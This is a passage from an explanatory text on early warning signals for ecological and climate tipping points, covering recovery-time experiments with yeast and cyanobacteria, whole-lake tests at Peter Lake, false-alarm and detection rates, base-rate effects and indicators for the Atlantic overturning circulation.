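where σ is the standard deviation of the natural fluctuations. Passive observation for 50 recovery times therefore gives an error of about 20 per cent. A single push ten times the size of the natural fluctuations does equally well, and most of that recovery is over within three recovery times.

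The difficulty is that a push of that size may not be small. In the fold equation, a push of size d towards the unstable state changes as

dd/dt = −(2√m − d)·d

so it starts to recover at the rate 2√m − d instead of 2√m. At m = 1, a push of 0.2 recovers at an initial rate of 1.8 instead of 2, which is a tolerable error. At m = 0.01 the same push puts the system exactly on the hilltop, and anything larger causes the transition that the test was supposed to warn about. Pushing the other way is safe in this equation, but the initial rate is then 2√m + d, which makes the system look more stable than it is. Near a fold, researchers need gentler pushes just as the natural fluctuations are growing and making gentle pushes harder to see.

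### Cyanobacteria and yeast

Microbes suit these tests because they grow quickly and are easy to replace. Veraart and colleagues (2012) tested cyanobacteria under light stress. Strong light harms the cells, but a dense culture shades itself, which creates the positive feedback needed for a collapse. The researchers raised the light in steps, repeatedly diluted the culture and timed its regrowth. Recovery slowed as the light approached the level at which the culture collapsed.

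This experiment gave direct evidence of slowing in a living population, but it did not directly determine where the tipping point was, as Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) point out in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*. They also object that in an earlier experiment with water fleas, the population probably passed through a transcritical bifurcation and declined without a catastrophic jump.

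*Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, another experiment on light-stressed cyanobacteria, did find hysteresis between two stable states. It also found that the cyanobacteria adapted during the experiment, which altered their response. This is a problem for any method based on repeated pushes, because the population may have changed between the first push and the tenth.

Dai and colleagues wanted a living system whose fold they could map before looking for warnings. They used budding yeast, which breaks down sucrose outside its cells, so each cell benefits from sugar its neighbours release. Growth per cell was about 40 per cent higher at intermediate densities than at low ones. Every day they moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh medium. A dilution factor of 750 means they kept one part in 750, so the yeast had to multiply 750-fold in a day to hold its density.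 The dilution factor was the control parameter, and raising it is equivalent to raising the death rate.

To find the equilibria, the experimenters started cultures at many densities and compared each day's density with the next. Cultures that started above a critical density settled at a stable level, and those below it died out. They repeated this at eight dilution factors. At a dilution factor of 250, the cultures always reached the stable density. Between 500 and 1,600, they could either persist or go extinct, and the stable and critical densities moved closer together as dilution increased. Above 1,600, every culture collapsed. The experimenters thus measured a fold bifurcation directly instead of inferring it from a model.

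The researchers then let cultures settle for four days at four dilution factors between 250 and 825, and disturbed them by adding 30 grams of salt per litre for one day. Cultures at low dilution recovered, but the salt pushed those at higher dilution below the critical density, and they went extinct.

In a separate test, Dai and colleagues tracked the natural fluctuations of undisturbed cultures for five days, with at least 46 replicates at each dilution factor. As the fold approached, the standard deviation more than doubled and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose more than fourfold. Part of the rise in the coefficient of variation must come from the falling mean density. The autocorrelation time, which for a linear system equals the recovery time, rose from under two days to over a week. Skewness showed no systematic change, and the researchers'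 simulations suggested that none would be detectable with samples this size.

They also estimated the return time separately, by fitting an exponential curve to cultures approaching equilibrium, and it clearly increased too. The autocorrelation would have been high without any slowing down if some cultures had stayed slightly denser than others for a reason unrelated to recovery, such as small differences in handling. Those differences are less likely to explain the increase in the fitted return time.

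It is less clear how early the warning came. Dai and colleagues say that the fluctuations began to grow substantially at a dilution factor of about 1,000, "well before the bifurcation". But a culture diluted 1,000-fold must double 10.0 times a day to maintain its population, compared with 10.6 times for one diluted 1,600-fold. The yeast's required growth rate was therefore already within about 6 per cent of its limit.

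In the salt test, which used dilution factors up to 825, a one-day shock was already killing cultures before the variance had risen much. The autocorrelation time increased markedly only above 1,200. A manager watching the fluctuations would have had little reason for concern, even though a one-day shock could destroy the population.

How quickly a system recovers from a small disturbance depends on how steep its basin is near the bottom. Its ability to survive a large one depends on how far away the basin's edge is. In the simplest fold equation, the recovery rate and the distance to the unstable state both equal 2√m, but in general the two need not be related. Arani, Carpenter and colleagues likewise link autocorrelation and variance to the basin's slope. Estimating the chance of escape also requires knowing something about the basin's width and how large the shocks can be.

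Each yeast culture in the fluctuation test stayed at one dilution factor, so the experiment compared conditions at different distances from the fold. It did not test whether someone watching a single deteriorating population would have noticed the approaching collapse in time. Later yeast experiments came closer to this, with death rates that slowly increased or nutrients that slowly declined. The coefficient of variation and autocorrelation rose before collapse in both cases, but the indicators performed differently across environments.

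### Measuring in short bursts

The five-day yeast test also shows that a short, intensive measurement can be informative. Researchers can measure a system in bursts, estimate a recovery rate from each burst, and compare the estimates, instead of following the system continuously for years. This suits systems that recover within minutes or days but approach a threshold over months, because the control parameter barely changes within a burst and there is little trend to remove.

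The precision is limited by how many recovery times a burst contains. More frequent readings don't help once they are much closer together than the recovery time. By the formula for passive observation, a burst of 50 recovery times gives an error of 20 per cent. If the recovery rate then falls to a tenth of that value, a burst of the same length contains only five recovery times and the error is about 63 per cent. Bursts therefore have to get longer as the system slows down to maintain precision.

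Short bursts also tend to make a slow system look faster than it is. Analysts usually subtract the average of each burst, which removes fluctuations slower than the burst itself, and those are the ones that should be growing.

Replicates can solve both problems. One yeast culture followed for five days would reveal almost nothing about a recovery time of a week. But 46 cultures with four day-to-day changes each provide 184 culture-days, or about 26 recovery times, which gives an error of roughly 28 per cent. Dai and colleagues also preserved the slow fluctuations by subtracting the average across cultures on each day instead of each culture's average over time. Few systems outside a laboratory have so many replicates. For a single lake or market, a deliberate push is the obvious way to get more information from a short burst of measurements, if the push is safe.

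### Recovery over distance

Disturbing only part of a system may be safer. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* compares two disturbances in a simulated landscape under harvesting. One removed 10 per cent of the biomass everywhere, and the other removed all the biomass from 1 per cent of the landscape, a much smaller total loss. Recovery from each took longer at a harvest rate of 2.55, close to the tipping point, than at 2, far from it.

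The local test works for a somewhat different reason. The modellers note that the slower recovery it measures "is not strictly due to critical slowing down". The bare patch is far from equilibrium, so the linear formula does not apply, and the patch refills partly from its surroundings. The local recovery time is therefore better for making comparisons within one landscape than for estimating r.

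Field evidence from salt marshes also supports this. *Slower recovery forewarns tipping points in salt marsh ecosystems* (2017), from the Dutch sea research institute NIOZ, reports that an international team led by the institute found slower recovery from minor disturbances to be a sign of an approaching tipping point. The announcement calls the tipping point "imminent" when recovery slows, which is too strong as a general rule because slowing can begin far from a threshold and can also precede a smooth decline.

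In connected populations, researchers can measure recovery over distance instead of time. Dai, Korolev and Gore (2013), in *Slower recovery in space before collapse of connected populations*, did this with yeast. Their recovery length is the distance that connected populations need to recover from a disturbance in space. To see why it should grow, imagine a row of populations next to a patch that is permanently in poor condition. Let y be the deviation from the healthy density at distance x from the patch, and let k describe how strongly individuals disperse. Close to equilibrium, dispersal and recovery balance when

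k · d²y/dx² = r·y

The solution is y(x) = y(0) · exp(−x/L), with L = √(k/r). As r falls, the damage reaches further into the healthy region. In this approximation, a tenfold fall in the recovery rate makes the recovery length only about 3.2 times longer, so the recovery length responds less strongly than the recovery time does.

Recovery length may be a better indicator in practice than measures based on fluctuations. In connected yeast populations, two fluctuation-based indicators rose before collapse, but by less than in isolated populations. Dai, Korolev and Gore suggest this is because dispersal evens out local differences. Recovery length rose substantially, and it can be measured from a spatial pattern, without a long record. The method needs a disturbance that stands out from its surroundings. Dispersal must also stay roughly constant, because an increase lengthens recovery length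 even if stability has not changed.

The type of disturbance also matters. *The three regimes of spatial recovery* compares this experiment with a superficially similar study of how a local extinction affects a network of populations. It concludes that the two belong to different recovery regimes and are relevant in entirely different settings, so recovery length is not a universal measure of spatial stability.

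### Using recovery to forecast a threshold

Wissel originally hoped to extrapolate the return time to the threshold. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* does something similar with yeast, and one of its tests starts beyond the tipping point, where dilution is too high for the population to survive. The experimenters disturbed cultures at dilution factors of 1,800, 1,700 and 1,600, with seven replicates in each experiment, and measured the rate of return at every density the cultures passed through.

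The fold equation shows why this can reveal an equilibrium that does not exist yet. When m is negative, x falls at the speed |m| + x². It falls most slowly at x = 0, where the two equilibria will appear when m reaches zero, and its speed there is |m|. Measuring this minimum speed at several values of the control parameter therefore indicates where the equilibrium will appear and how much further conditions must change.

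The yeast population returned to equilibrium more slowly as the dilution factor decreased, and the return was slowest at about 39,000 cells per microlitre. The experimenters therefore predicted that the population would jump to that density or higher if dilution decreased further. Such a forecast could help in restoring a collapsed population, but it requires large disturbances because the population has to be measured at the density where the new equilibrium will form.

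### Peter Lake

Laboratory cultures have few species, no weather and many replicates. Whole-lake experiments are more realistic but lack the replicates. They are also experiments in a different sense, since researchers deliberately change the control parameter but still compute the warnings from natural fluctuations.

Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added largemouth bass, a predatory fish, to Peter Lake in the northern United States over three years. They wanted to shift a food web dominated by small fish to one dominated by their predators. They left an adjacent lake, Paul Lake, unmanipulated as a reference. Warning signals appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before the shift was complete. Dai and colleagues note that models predicted a fold in this food web, but that the lake experiment did not map one.

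Weather is an unlikely explanation, because the reference lake had the same summers. The difference between the lakes could still be due to chance. If the bass had no effect, Peter Lake would still have had an even chance of showing the larger rise in any one indicator. Frequent measurements within each lake are good evidence that its fluctuations changed, but the comparison between lakes still has a sample of only two.

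In the next experiments, on algal blooms, Carpenter, Batt and colleagues added nutrients to Peter Lake and nearby Tuesday Lake, again with Paul Lake as the reference (*Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms*, 2015). Sensors took a reading every five minutes, and the researchers computed indicators over 28-day windows of about 8,000 readings each. But if the algae's recovery time were one day, a window would span only 28 recovery times, and the estimated recovery rate would have an error of about 27 per cent.

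To decide when a change was large enough for an alarm, they used quickest detection, a family of methods for noticing a change soon after it happens while limiting false alarms. A common version updates a score R with each new observation:

R(new) = (1 + R(old)) · L

Here L is the probability of the observation if the system has changed, divided by its probability if it has not. If each observation is twice as likely under a change, the score rises from 0 to 2, 6, 14 and then 30. If each is half as likely, the score never exceeds 1. An alarm sounds when the score passes a chosen limit A. If the observations are independent and the unchanged system is described correctly, the average wait for a false alarm is at least A observations. Indicators from overlapping windows are far from independent, so this guarantee doesn't directly apply to the lakes.

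*Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (2017) describes an experiment, led by Michael Pace, that used warning signals to decide when to stop adding nutrients to a lake. The researchers gradually enriched Peter Lake and monitored two other lakes for comparison, one without added nutrients and one that they enriched continuously. They had set limits for the resilience indicators in advance and planned to stop enriching Peter Lake once the indicators exceeded them. According to the University of Virginia, algal growth declined quickly after they stopped, and conditions became similar to those in the unenriched lake. The continuously enriched lake developed a large bloom. Pace said that the monitoring system had detected warnings more than two weeks before the bloom.

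This experiment is stronger evidence than a warning found after the fact because the researchers fixed the limits beforehand, acted on the alarm before they knew the outcome, and had a comparison lake that shows what continued enrichment could do. It is good evidence that an alarm can come early enough for action to work, at least where people can shut off the nutrient supply at once.

The reversal does not show that Peter Lake was close to a tipping point. Cutting nutrients would also reduce algae in a lake that responds smoothly to them, and the quick recovery gives no sign of hysteresis. If there was a fold, the researchers seem to have stopped adding nutrients before the lake crossed it, whereas managers at Lake Veluwe acted only after the clear state had gone. Researchers also cannot estimate a false-alarm rate from one successful alarm, because nobody knows whether Peter Lake would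 have bloomed if the enrichment had continued.

It is also unclear how much the resilience indicators added. An ordinary limit on the amount of algal pigment in the water might have led to the same decision, perhaps only a few days later. To test that, researchers would need to enrich several lakes, then stop adding nutrients to some based on the indicators and to others based on the pigment limit or on a random date.

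## How often do the indicators raise false alarms or miss transitions?

Estimating error rates requires many more cases than the single alarm at Peter Lake, including some in which no transition was approaching. Researchers can then compute the detection rate, which is the share of transitions preceded by a warning, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of cases without a transition that triggered a warning. Neither rate means much alone, because an indicator could detect every transition by warning constantly or avoid false alarms by never warning.

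### Choosing a threshold

Suppose that an indicator's score averages 0 among stable systems and 1.5 among systems approaching a transition, and that in both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The groups overlap, so any threshold for sounding the alarm produces some errors:

| Alarm threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 84% |
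| 1 | 16% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 31% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the alarm never sounds, to the top right, where it always does. The curve for a useless indicator follows the diagonal, because lowering the threshold raises both rates equally. The curve for a perfect indicator passes through the top left corner. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen system approaching a transition scores higher than a randomly chosen stable one. It is 0.5 for a useless indicator, 1 for a perfect one and 0.86 in this example.

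Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, measured both false alarms and missed transitions in living populations. They kept a single-celled predator, *Didinium*, in tubes and fed it another microbe. In some tubes they cut the food supply to zero over 10, 15 or 20 days, and in others they held it constant. They compared 16 populations that passed a bifurcation (probably a transcritical one) on the way to extinction with 10 constantly fed populations. For each population they standardised several indicators and added them into one score. They counted an alarm when the score exceeded its running mean by a set number of standard deviations (σ).

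With a threshold of 1σ, warnings appeared up to 16 days before the bifurcation, but more than half of the stable populations also triggered a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 2σ reduced the false-alarm rate to about 10 per cent, with a detection rate as high as 65 per cent. The earliest reliable warnings then came 10 or 11 days before the bifurcation, about five days later than with 1σ.

These rates are encouraging, but the 10 per cent false-alarm rate represents one false alarm among 10 stable populations, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from under 1 to about 45 per cent. Clements and Ozgul also tried 127 combinations of indicators and reported the rates for those that performed best on the same data, so a new experiment would probably give worse results. The best combination included the average and spread of body size, which are sensible to measure in a starving predator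 but are not generic indicators.

A fixed threshold also stops working on long records, as Clements and Ozgul acknowledge. If daily scores were independent and normally distributed, a stable population would have a 37 per cent chance of crossing the 2σ threshold within 20 days and a 90 per cent chance within 100 days. Real scores are correlated from day to day, so the chance of a false alarm rises more slowly as the record gets longer.

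For the same reason, an error rate can be calculated only if each warning covers a fixed period. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* treats a warning as a prediction that the system will tip within such a period. Without one, nobody could show that an alarm was false, since the transition might still be coming. The error rate also depends on when the forecast is made. *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (2026) computes separate ROC curves for successive times in a simple model of ocean circulation under rapid forcing. By year 400, when the modellers begin to remove the fresh water they had added, the salinity of the northern ocean alone gives a nearly perfect curve.

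### Error rates when the theory is right

Laboratory populations can fail to match the theory, so it helps to know how well the indicators would perform if the theory's assumptions held. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) used three records that ended in a transition: a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas and an Antarctic ice core covering the onset of a glaciation. They fitted two simple models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system drifting towards a fold. They then generated 500 artificial records from each model and calculated how consistently the variance rose in each, using Kendall's τ.

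| Record | Data points | Transitions detected, at 5% false alarms | False alarms, at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 81% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 93% |

Rising variance was no better than guessing for the water fleas and the ice core. Autocorrelation did little better than chance on these two records, and even a simulated stable population produced an autocorrelation τ of 0.7. Half of the artificial systems were approaching a fold slowly and with well-behaved noise, so violated assumptions don't explain the failure of variance. A model-based indicator separated the two sets of ice-core records without error, so the variance trend missed information that was in the data.

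These rates are valid only if the fitted models describe the real systems, and they apply only to records of these lengths and rates of change. We can infer little from them about a lake with a sensor reading every five minutes. But records of 16 to 121 points are typical in ecology, and few field records come from systems that follow the theory as closely as these do.

### Tests on long field records

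In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016) studied 126 records of 55 kinds of organism, from plankton to seabirds, in British lakes and the North Sea. The records averaged 39 years in length. The researchers looked for turning points, where a population's trend changed significantly (from stable to falling, for example). They counted a warning as correct if a significant rise in variance or autocorrelation had started or ended in the ten years before a turning point.

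Of the 170 cases for variance, 9 per cent were correct warnings, 53 per cent were false alarms and 38 per cent were missed detections. For autocorrelation, the shares of 152 cases were 13, 47 and 40 per cent. The cases exclude quiet periods with neither an alarm nor a turning point, so these shares are not the rates on a ROC curve. They imply that warnings from variance preceded about 20 per cent of the turning points, and warnings from autocorrelation about 24 per cent.

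Random alarms might have done as well, because the average record had 0.38 significant changes in variance per decade. If those changes fell at random, a ten-year window would contain at least one up to about 30 per cent of the time. Burthe and colleagues tested whether the timing of the changes was associated with the turning points in the 35 records that had them. They found a significant association in two, no more than expected by chance from that many tests.

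A defender of the indicators could object that most turning points are nothing like critical transitions. A growing population that levels off has a turning point, but there is no reason to expect critical slowing down beforehand. Burthe and colleagues reply that critical slowing down can also precede smooth transitions, but this happens only when the system becomes unusually sensitive to its conditions, and they had no way of checking whether it had.

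In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues gave the indicators a fairer test by selecting five freshwater systems, including Lake Veluwe, where ecologists understood the mechanism and had reason to suspect a critical transition. They tested autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness and the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations in 16 records that each ended at an abrupt shift, for a total of 64 tests.

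The indicators moved in the predicted direction in 56 per cent of the tests. At least one of the four did so in 14 of the 16 records, but 15 would be expected if each indicator were an independent coin toss. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in five records, compared with four expected from coin tosses. Only three of the 64 trends were significant in more than half of the comparisons with surrogate series. In Lake Veluwe, all four indicators failed in the record of light blocked by matter other than algae, even though mud was the main cause of the lake's turbidity.

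O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, had a group of similar systems known to be stable, which both of these studies lacked. They sorted plankton records from nine lakes into 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. The best method combined the records of several kinds of plankton and compared each new value with a running average. It classified 59 per cent of monthly cases correctly (95 per cent credible interval 38 to 77) and 71 per cent of yearly cases (47 to 87). Both intervals include 50 per cent. The traditional method, a rolling window on one series at a time, was right in only 29 per cent of yearly cases.

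Even these figures are a best case, because O'Brien and colleagues chose the detrending and seasonal adjustment that worked best on the transitioning series. The 44 series also seem to reflect only four events, since they identified critical transitions in just four lakes, in either the plant or the animal plankton. And because 85 per cent of the series had no transition, always predicting "no transition" would have been right more often than the best method, even though it would have missed every transition.

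They also tested EWSNet, a machine-learning classifier, in two versions that differed in whether the training data had been rescaled:

| Version of EWSNet | Data | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | Monthly | 92% | 80% |
| Unscaled | Yearly | 88% | 94% |
| Scaled | Monthly | 12% | 23% |
| Scaled | Yearly | 8% | 3% |

All four pairs, including the one with a detection rate of 92 per cent, lie close to the diagonal of the ROC curve, so rescaling mostly changed how readily the classifier gave warnings and did little to help it tell the two groups apart. EWSNet's developers recommend adapting it to each lake, which O'Brien and colleagues did not do, so the result is stronger evidence against using EWSNet unadapted than against machine learning in general.

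More frequent measurements might help. Alena Gsell told Resource (2017), Wageningen University's magazine, that her team had worked with weekly or fortnightly samples, and that new equipment could take measurements every day or even every hour. However, frequent temperature readings from honey bee hives have since given poor results. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* reports trends consistent with slowing down, but they did little to distinguish colonies that later collapsed from colonies that survived. A fall in the average temperature did slightly better, though still not well. The study's mathematical models of colonies do slow down before collapse, so the signal can exist in the dynamics and still be almost useless for forecasting.

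### The bias from studying only collapses

Most research on warnings looks back from a known collapse. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) compare this with a mistake from a 1968 criminal case in California. An expert witness argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched. But in a large population, a few innocent people may match too, so the chance that an innocent person would match is different from the chance that a person who matches is innocent.

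Boettiger and Hastings tested whether selecting records that end in collapse can produce false alarms. They simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size, and held all conditions constant so that it never approached a bifurcation. Some populations eventually collapsed by chance, and they collected 266 of these. They cut off each record just before the collapse, while the population was still above the critical size, and computed the trends in variance and autocorrelation. Strong rises in both indicators were more likely in these records than in the simulations as a whole, although the same process had generated all of them.

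A population that wanders far from equilibrium usually gets pulled back, so one that escapes has to do it quickly, through a series of steps in the same direction. Successive population sizes during the escape are close to one another and far from the average, so they raise the autocorrelation and the variance if they fill enough of the window.

Boettiger and Hastings do not count these as successes, even though the populations did collapse, because each population was still likely to recover at the time of the forecast. Someone who acted on every such excursion would mostly be reacting to ones that ended in recovery. Researchers could avoid the bias by ending the record before the final excursion began, but they would need to know where the equilibrium was, and the equilibrium moves in a system that is really approaching a fold.

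Experiments with replicates avoid the problem because the experimenters keep the cases that did not collapse. Field researchers also need such cases but seldom publish them. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* (Rozek, Camp and Reed, 2017) is a rare example. Ornithologists disagreed about whether two forest bird species had begun to decline after a competitor started spreading in 2000. Over 25 years of annual counts, the indicators showed no consistent rise, and the populations showed no clear decline. This looks like a true negative, but with only 25 data points the indicators might well have shown no rise even if a transition had been approaching.

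The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as a transition. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, a 2026 study of students practising mathematics, illustrates this.

 

*Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) reports that almost 78 per cent of students whose practice scores gave early warnings later had a major change in their grades. Most of the apparent false alarms therefore preceded some real change, though not always dropping out. Counting these changes as successful warnings is reasonable if the same rule applies to students who triggered no warning. Otherwise, the looser definition of success will improve the figures for any alarm.

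### When transitions are rare

Someone who has just heard an alarm wants to know the probability that it is right. The detection and false-alarm rates are not enough to work this out, because it also depends on the base rate, or how common transitions are among the windows being monitored. If d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, then

share of alarms that are right = d·b / [d·b + f·(1 − b)]

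Take an alarm with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, which is far better than anything in the field tests above, and apply it to 100,000 windows:

| Base rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

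With one transition per 1,000 windows, under 2 per cent of alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. The ROC curve is the same in every row of the table, so an indicator can have a large area under the curve even when nearly all its alarms are false.

The alarm still raises the probability of a transition from 0.1 to 1.8 per cent, which may justify a closer look. A second, independent alarm would raise it to about 24 per cent, but alarms from overlapping windows are not independent.

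The base rate depends on the unit of monitoring as well as on the system. According to *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology*, about half of clients have at least one sudden change in symptoms during treatment. This per-client base rate is the favourable case in the first row of the table. But if half of clients have one sudden change each and a therapist checks for warnings in 50 separate windows per client, the base rate per window is 1 in 100 and only 15 per cent of alarms are right.

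Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, compare the problem to a car alarm. A burglary will probably set it off, but so will a passing truck or a thunderclap, and those are more common. They recommend that researchers state the odds explicitly, using Bayes' rule:

odds after the signal = likelihood ratio × odds before the signal

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed signal if a tipping point is approaching, divided by its probability if none is. In the example above, it is 90/5 = 18.

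One illustration uses a simple model of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which can either collapse at a tipping point or weaken smoothly, depending on the model's settings. Suppose an indicator rises with a τ of 0.3, which passes the usual significance test. In the simulations, that value was about five times as likely before a smooth weakening as before a collapse, a likelihood ratio of 0.191. If experts had considered a smooth weakening twice as likely as a collapse, the prior odds of a collapse would be 0.5. After the signal, the odds of a collapse would be 0.191 × 0.5 = 0.0955, or a probability of 8.7 per cent.

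In this example, a statistically significant warning lowered the probability of a collapse from 33 per cent to about 9 per cent. The numbers are arbitrary, and Rietkerk and colleagues say nobody should draw conclusions about the real Atlantic from them. But the example shows that a signal is useful only if it is more likely before a tipping point than under the other plausible explanations. The main difficulty is the prior probability, which has to come from climate models, evidence about past climates or expert judgement, all of which are uncertain.

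Testing many places at once creates further false alarms. Rietkerk and colleagues examined surface air temperature in a climate simulation of the years 1120 to 1270, which include the huge Samalas eruption of 1257. Testing each location separately at the 5 per cent level, they found significant rises in autocorrelation over 20 per cent of the Earth's surface and in variance over 24 per cent. Chance can produce well over 5 per cent because neighbouring locations share the same weather and the same eruption, so false signals come in large patches. In a period like this one, significant trends would have to cover about 30 per cent of the surface before the overall pattern was significant, and neither indicator reached that.

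### Resilience, and the cost of being wrong

Some researchers have responded to results like these by changing what they claim. Marten Scheffer, who led the 2009 review that popularised the field, told Resource that "a shift can never be predicted because it also involves a coincidental effect". He said his group could still measure whether a system was losing resilience, so it now used the term "indicators of resilience" instead of "early warning signals". Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes similarly recommend reading the indicators as probabilistic assessments of changing resilience.

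According to the theory, a lake can lose resilience for years and then regain it without tipping. So in many of the false alarms in the field tests, the indicators may have correctly measured a loss of resilience that didn't lead to a transition.

But the claim that the indicators measure resilience also needs testing. Autocorrelation and variance are supposed to reflect the same recovery rate, so if both measured resilience well in the records that Gsell and colleagues studied, they should have agreed more often than by chance. Resource also reports Scheffer's own caution that temperature differences can cause slowing without any ecological weakness. The natural test is whether systems with rising indicators recover more slowly from the next known disturbance, as the yeast cultures did. The claim still needs that evidence for lakes.

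The other defence is that false alarms are worth tolerating when missing a transition would do serious harm. Boettiger and Hastings point out that conventional significance testing has the opposite bias, because it fixes the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent regardless of how many catastrophes are missed. *From trends to optimized forecasts* argues that the threshold should depend on the harms and benefits of acting, which differ between decision-makers.

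A simple version of the calculation assumes that acting on a correct alarm prevents the whole loss. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs A, the expected cost per window is

b·(1 − d)·M + (1 − b)·f·A

This example uses the bell-curve scores from the start of this section and assumes one transition per 1,000 windows. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best threshold is 0.75, which detects 77 per cent of transitions and gives false alarms in 23 per cent of stable windows. This cuts the expected harm by more than half compared with having no alarm. If a miss does only 100 times as much harm, the best threshold is about 2.3, which detects 22 per cent of transitions and cuts the expected harm by only about 10 per cent.

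Tolerating false alarms doesn't make an indicator useful, however, if it can't distinguish systems approaching a transition from stable ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the unscaled EWSNet may have merit where missing a transition is worse than intervening unnecessarily. But on yearly data it gave warnings for 94 per cent of the stable series, so acting on them would be almost the same as intervening everywhere, which managers can do without an indicator if the stakes justify it. *From trends to optimized forecasts* similarly argues that one should simply take an action that has no downside and helps if the system tips.

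False alarms also do harm that the formula leaves out. Rietkerk and colleagues support precaution on climate change whether or not tipping points are imminent, but they worry that failed predictions of imminent tipping could undermine the case for cutting emissions. In the example with one transition per 1,000 windows, there are 55 false alarms for every correct one. People may well have stopped responding by the time the correct one arrives, which would remove the benefit of detecting the transition.

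## What do the indicators say about tipping points in the climate?

Researchers can test the indicators by enriching several lakes or diluting dozens of yeast cultures, but there is only one Atlantic overturning circulation and one Greenland ice sheet, and neither has collapsed since measurements began. The nearest substitute is the record of abrupt changes in parts of the climate in the distant past, whose outcomes are known.

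### Abrupt shifts in the ancient climate

*Destabilization of Earth system tipping elements* (Boers, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Nature Geoscience*, lists several ancient transitions that followed a rise in the indicators. They include a burst of warming 56 million years ago, another transition 23 million years ago, and the ends of several glacial periods in the last million years. But researchers chose these records because they end in abrupt shifts, so the list cannot be used to estimate the indicators' false-alarm rate.

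The Dansgaard–Oeschger events, abrupt warmings during the last ice age, are a better test because they happened repeatedly. They were probably linked to changes in the Atlantic's circulation and are recorded in the oxygen isotopes in Greenland's ice. *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (2026) counts 17 shifts from cold to warm in one ice core that reaches back about 60,000 years and describes the conclusions of earlier studies as "deeply divided".

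Researchers disagree about whether random shocks caused the shifts, in which case there would be little or no slowing beforehand. Ditlevsen and Johnsen argued in 2010 that signs of slowing are very hard to find in the ice cores. *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials* (2015) supports them and concludes that the warmings were partly noise-induced. In *Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (2011), however, Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues found weak signals when they took the events together, and they thought a bifurcation was the most likely explanation. Later studies found signals in fluctuations lasting decades.

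These results are more compatible than they seem. A noisy system drifting towards a fold will usually jump before reaching it, when its indicators have risen only a little. A rise that small could be undetectable before any single event but still show up in an average over 17 events, because averaging cuts the random error to about a quarter. The pooled signal would then be evidence about the mechanism, but it would have given little warning of any single event.

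The evidence for these indicators is weaker in Antarctica. *Decadal-scale onset and termination of Antarctic ice-mass loss during the last deglaciation* looked for rising autocorrelation and variance before abrupt episodes of ice loss recorded in marine sediment, and found them in only a minority of cases. Sediment records are coarse and noisy, so they may not have preserved a real signal.

### The Atlantic overturning circulation

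The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. It may have two stable states because of the salt-advection feedback. Salt makes the northern surface water dense enough to sink, which helps keep the circulation going. A weaker circulation delivers less salt, so less water sinks, and the circulation weakens further. Fresh water from rain, rivers and melting ice also weakens the circulation by making the surface water less salty.

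Continuous measurements of the strength of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation began only in 2004. *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Boers, 2021) therefore uses eight indirect indices, four based on sea-surface temperature since 1870 and four on salinity since 1900. One common index is the temperature of the subpolar gyre, a rotating current system south of Greenland, minus the global average. The gyre should cool relative to the rest of the ocean if the circulation brings it less heat.

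Boers estimated the recovery rate r directly by regressing each index's rate of change on its deviation from equilibrium within a sliding window. Near equilibrium, the rate of change is about −r times the deviation, plus random shocks. The regression allowed the autocorrelation of the shocks to change over time, which guards against one of the main causes of false warnings. Over about a century, r fell almost linearly from near 1 to near 0. Variance and autocorrelation also rose significantly in nearly every index. Boers concluded that the circulation may have lost almost all its stability.

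*Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints* (Ben-Yami, Skiba and colleagues, including Boers, 2023) tests whether flaws in the data could have produced this result. Early ships measured few parts of the ocean, and some datasets fill the gaps with estimates. For the subpolar gyre index, r fell by about 0.6 per century in a dataset that leaves the gaps empty and by 0.5 in one that fills them. Both declines are substantial, but only about half of what Boers's summary suggests.

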